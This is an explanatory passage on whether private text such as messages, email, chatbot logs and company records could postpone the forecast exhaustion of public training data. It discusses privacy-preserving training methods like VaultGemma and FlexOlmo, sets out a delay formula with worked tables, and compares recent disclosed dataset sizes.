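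A provision in the Council's proposal could make sales easier in Europe. According to KIberblick, records with names replaced by codes would not count as personal data for a buyer who cannot identify the people behind them. Free text is difficult to treat this way because an email can identify its writer through a job, a place or an event even when no name appears. The change would not affect trade secret protections.

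### Training without giving up the data

Several techniques aim to let a model learn from private records while limiting what it can reveal or what the owner must hand over. The most precise guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and any set S of possible trained models. The training procedure M is differentially private if

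P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a very small probability that the bound fails. In practice, the developer limits each training example's influence on the model's parameters, then adds random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, along with some of what the model should learn.

Google measured how much differential privacy weakens a model with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It had ε of at most 2 and δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, so adding or removing one training record could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, plus δ. Google found no detectable memorization when it gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it continued with the next 50. But the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On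 TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored about 11 percent, compared with about 40 percent for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

The protection also depends on what counts as a record, which for VaultGemma was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A fact that appears in only one sequence gets the full protection, but a secret that someone repeats in hundreds of messages does not. Protecting everything a person has written would require more noise or much more data. Google also trained VaultGemma on the same kind of mostly public text as its other models, so the project showed the method's drawbacks without making any private source available for training.

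FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, lets data owners contribute to a shared model while keeping control of their data. Each owner takes a copy of a public model, trains an additional component, called an expert, on its own records, and contributes the expert without sharing the records. The combined model passes each token to the most suitable experts, and an owner can withdraw later by having its expert removed. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks and found that adding the independently trained experts improved on the public model by 41 percent on average.

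The result is substantial, but the experiment used seven stand-ins for private data, including news, code and Reddit posts. It did not show that hospitals or banks would take part. The expert can also reveal some of its training text. The researchers suggested that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy, which would bring back the loss of quality.

Trask and Strahm's proposal, attribution-based control, goes further than either method. Data owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data could support and be paid each time, while users would choose which sources to rely on. The proposal would combine separable models such as FlexOlmo with encrypted computation and differential privacy. Trask and Strahm say the computing overhead is comparable to that of ordinary web encryption. This looks optimistic for some of their listed methods, particularly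 computing directly on encrypted data, and it leaves out the loss of quality measured in VaultGemma. They acknowledge that nobody has yet assembled the parts into a working system and propose a government program to do it.

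## How far would private text move the forecast?

Epoch estimated in 2024 that private text would delay the exhaustion of the stock by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues based this on a total of 3 quadrillion tokens, including 2 quadrillion from closed platforms and messaging apps. They expected the actual delay to be shorter because access to private text is limited and its quality is lower.

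A year and a half may seem short for three times as much text. The reason is that training datasets have grown so quickly.

### Why three times the text buys so little time

Suppose the largest dataset grows by g orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If private text makes the stock k times larger, the largest dataset must also grow by a further factor of k before it takes in the whole stock. That takes

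delay = log₁₀(k) / g years.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the stock adds the same amount of time. Villalobos and colleagues estimated g at 0.38, or growth of 2.4 times a year. Epoch has since published two higher rates, 2.7 times a year in *AI in 2030* and 3.7 in its running table.

| Yearly growth of datasets | Delay if k = 3 | Delay if k = 10 | k needed for a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
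| 2 times | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 32 |
| 2.4 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 80 |
| 2.7 times | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 140 |
| 3.7 times | 0.8 years | 1.8 years | 690 |

Doubling each year reproduces Epoch's figure of a year and a half. Compute-optimal training would also require this rate if computation grew fourfold each year. Epoch may have arrived at its figure this way, since half the weight in its forecast goes to a projection from computing power. The formula leaves out growth in the stock, but this makes little difference. If public and private text both grew by 10 percent a year, the top of Epoch's range for the web, the delay for k = 3 would rise from 1.3 years to 1.4.

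The starting estimate of the indexed web matters more. Epoch's k of 3 depends on the upper estimate. Adding the same 2 quadrillion tokens to the central estimate of 510 trillion gives a k of 4.9 and a delay of 1.8 years. Appendix C of the paper, by contrast, overstates the delay. It describes the deep web as about the same size as the indexed web and says that using it would delay the bottleneck by "a couple years", but doubling the stock adds only about ten months at Epoch's growth rate.

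Even the highest estimates of private text would not move the forecast much. The high estimates given earlier for every kind of text add up to about 15,000 trillion tokens, 30 times the indexed web. If developers could use all of it, the full-use year would move from 2028 to about 2032, the end of Epoch's 80 percent interval.

### Allowing for access and quality

No developer can use all private text, and some of it would teach a model very little. Both limits fit into the formula for k:

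k = 1 + a × q × (non-public stock / public stock).

Here a is the access share, the fraction of non-public text that one developer can lawfully and practically use. The relative value, q, is how much a token of that text improves a model compared with a token of filtered web text. The ratio compares raw amounts of text, which is fair if filtering removes a similar share of both kinds. If filtering would remove more of the private text, q has to be lower to compensate. The values of a and q below are assumptions.

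| Case | a | q | Ratio of stocks | k | Delay at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything usable | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.3 years |
| One developer with partial access | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 months |
| Everything usable, plus ten years of email | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2.5 years |

The single-developer case is the most realistic, and even an access share of 0.2 is probably too high for most companies because so many messages are encrypted. The email case relies on Epoch's yearly flow of 625 trillion tokens. With the lower estimate of 600 trillion tokens for the whole decade, k falls to 3.6 and the delay falls to a year and a half.

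If OpenAI could train on all of the 180 to 360 trillion tokens that ChatGPT's users have entered, and each token was as useful for training as a token of web text, the forecast date would be four to seven months later than under the central estimate for the indexed web. Deleted chats, opt-outs, business accounts and text that users pasted from the web would all shorten the delay.

To prove the objection right, private text would have to be far more valuable per token than filtered web text. A developer with an access share of 0.2 would gain five years only if q were about 200, meaning that each token of messages or social media posts improved the model as much as 200 tokens of filtered web text.

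### What a token of private text is worth

Villalobos and colleagues thought social media posts were probably substantially lower in quality than web text, and said the quality of instant messages was not well documented. They consider one dataset higher in quality than another if training on a similar amount of it produces a better model. To measure q by that definition, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, replacing some of the web text in one model's training data with private text. No company with a large store of messages or email appears to have published such a comparison.

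Epoch's paper cites indirect evidence from a 2023 experiment on web text by Marion and colleagues, who started with text that ordinary filters had already cut to a fifth of its original size. They got the best model by discarding half of what remained. Epoch interprets this to mean that adding the discarded half back was no better than repeating the good half. Private text would therefore have to help more than training on good web pages again, which a developer can always do. If short WhatsApp messages are about as useful as the discarded pages, then q is close to zero and it does not matter how many quadrillions of tokens there are. Messages may be more useful for informal speech, or for languages with little text on the web.

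Developers' choices of training data give a weaker hint. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human writing, including web pages, public GitHub code, books and academic papers. Microsoft also runs Outlook, Teams and GitHub's private repositories, but lists none of them as sources. DeepSeek (2026) also lists only public and licensed data for pretraining its V4 models. Privacy law and customer contracts would be enough to explain both companies' choices, so the choices don't show that the private text is worthless.

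For company records, q could well be above 1, at least on the tasks the records document. The FlexOlmo results are some evidence for this, although that experiment used only stand-ins for private data.

Chatbot logs may be more useful as feedback than as bulk text. After pretraining, DeepSeek trains its models on question-and-answer pairs that its researchers produce, and a small portion of these may draw on what users typed. A developer can learn from logs what people ask for and where the model's answers fail, and a small sample can be enough to correct a common fault. Using logs this way doesn't noticeably increase the amount of training text, so it has almost no effect on the full-use year.

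### Other ways past the limit

Three times as much text would support nine times as much training computation, because the computation used in compute-optimal training grows with the square of the dataset size. Epoch AI reports that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would reach the ninefold increase in about 1.4 years.

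Private text would be useful even if it only lasted until something else limited training. Epoch estimated that public text could support a training run of at most 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Its report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that electricity and chip supply would allow runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030, with electricity likely to be the first limit. That is four times as much computation but needs only twice as much data, so doubling the stock of text would be enough to make electricity the tighter limit. But a developer in the partial-access case, with a k of 1.2, could use only 1.4 times the computation that public text allows.

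Public images and video could provide at least as much data. The same study said they might triple what is available, but its central figures, about 400 trillion tokens of visual data and 500 trillion of text, come closer to doubling it. The 2024 paper estimated 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, but the video figure seems too low. YouTube receives about a trillion seconds of video a year. At the paper's 30 tokens per second, that comes to 300 trillion tokens in ten years, but Villalobos and colleagues wrote 100 trillion. Dividing the corrected number by YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic gives about 4,300 trillion tokens for all video. Text, images and video together would then be ten times the indexed web, which agrees with the "10x or more" in *AI in 2030*.

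A tenfold increase would delay full use by 2.6 years, twice the delay from all the platform posts and private messages in Epoch's total. But this estimate has the same weakness, because nobody knows how much a second of video improves a model's use of language. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models still did worse on questions about images than on harder questions about text.

Developers can also undertrain a model, which means enlarging it without adding data, so that it gets far less text than its size calls for. According to a note in Epoch AI's scaling study, they could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 before the rate of improvement fell to a tenth of the compute-optimal rate. Undertraining is expensive, but it means that progress would slow gradually after the full-use year.

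Synthetic data (text that models generate) could make the stock of human writing much less important. Epoch AI estimated that having an existing model produce all the training text, reasoning step by step to raise its quality, would roughly double the total computation needed for training. With computation growing fivefold a year, that would delay progress by about five months. The estimate is speculative, and models that learn from too much machine-written text can get worse, which is called model collapse. Some developers already use synthetic text in bulk. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. Microsoft AI took the opposite approach and tried to remove machine-written text from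 its data.

### Jobs that the web does not document

The delay formula doesn't account for what a text contains. It implies that a trillion tokens of hospital records would postpone the full-use year by less than a day, regardless of what a model could learn from them.

willdepue argues that current training methods could automate most knowledge work if developers had the data. On this view, models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if their training covered those fields equally well. The pace of automation in each field would depend on how quickly developers could collect records of the work. A small improvement can also be worth a lot near the end, when it separates a system that does 99 percent of a job from one that does all of it. willdepue puts current spending on outside data vendors at about $7 billion a year and expects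 developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

Epoch AI took a similar but more cautious view in *AI in 2030* and acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence. It expected specialist data to become more valuable, particularly hard problems with checkable solutions and material on subjects that models handle badly, such as programming languages with little public code. It added that better search tools could reduce the need to train on such material, because a model could look it up.

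It is hard to tell how much of the gap between programming and other office work comes from missing data. Public code is plentiful, and programs are also easy to test, so a developer can have a model attempt thousands of problems and reward the attempts that pass. A legal brief has no such test, and access to every law firm's archive would not provide one. Private records would still help with law and medicine, but perhaps less than willdepue expects.

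A reader replying to the post argues that as these records become more valuable, the companies that own them have more reason to insist that AI vendors keep none of their data. The reader suggests models that learn on the job inside a company's own systems and send nothing back to the developer. Private records could then make AI more capable at one workplace after another without entering the kind of dataset that Epoch counts.

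### Is the forecast on track?

Llama 3 had 15 trillion training tokens in April 2024. At Epoch's historical growth rate of 2.4 times a year, that would grow to 36 trillion by April 2025 and 86 trillion by April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3 had 36 trillion in April 2025, and Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout that same month.

Since then the published numbers have barely risen. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* used more than 35 trillion. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion, and Inkling used 45 trillion, not all of it text. Each of these figures is at most about half of what the trend predicted.

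OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their training datasets, which may be larger than the disclosed ones. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A compute-optimal run of that size would use 41 trillion tokens, which is close to the size of the disclosed datasets.

Most of these recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Microsoft AI puts the compute-optimal range for its own design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while Epoch assumed 20. At the higher ratios, the same computation requires 2.2 to 3.2 times as much text, which brings the full-use year forward by 0.9 to 1.3 years. That would cancel most or all of the delay from tripling the stock. Epoch AI mentioned this possibility in 2024 but set it aside because the scaling of such models was poorly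 understood.

Epoch does not seem to have revised the forecast. None of the ten newest items in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the latest dated 3 December 2026, deals with the stock of text. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index still mentions projections that the stock will run out between 2026 and 2032, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*.

A shortage of text probably didn't slow the growth of datasets. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI's very large pretrained model GPT-4.5 was a disappointment, and that GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each GPT model being about a hundred times larger than the last. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. A compute-optimal run of that size needs 58 trillion tokens, about a fifth of Epoch's effective stock.

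Developers have instead put more computation into reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm rewards the attempts that succeed. This needs far less human writing. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and solutions and generated trillions of tokens while training on them. Microsoft AI's model had a pretraining set only twice the size of Llama 3's, with no worked examples of reasoning before reasoning training. It then scored 97 percent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students.

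Models can therefore improve a great deal while the amount of human text they train on stays nearly flat, so how long private text could delay full use of the stock depends on how fast datasets grow. If datasets resumed growing at 2.4 times a year from Inkling's 45 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2028, close to Epoch's original date. From Qwen3 to Inkling, however, the largest disclosed dataset grew by only about 20 percent a year. At that pace, datasets would not reach 300 trillion tokens until about 2037, and tripling the stock would delay full use by another six years.
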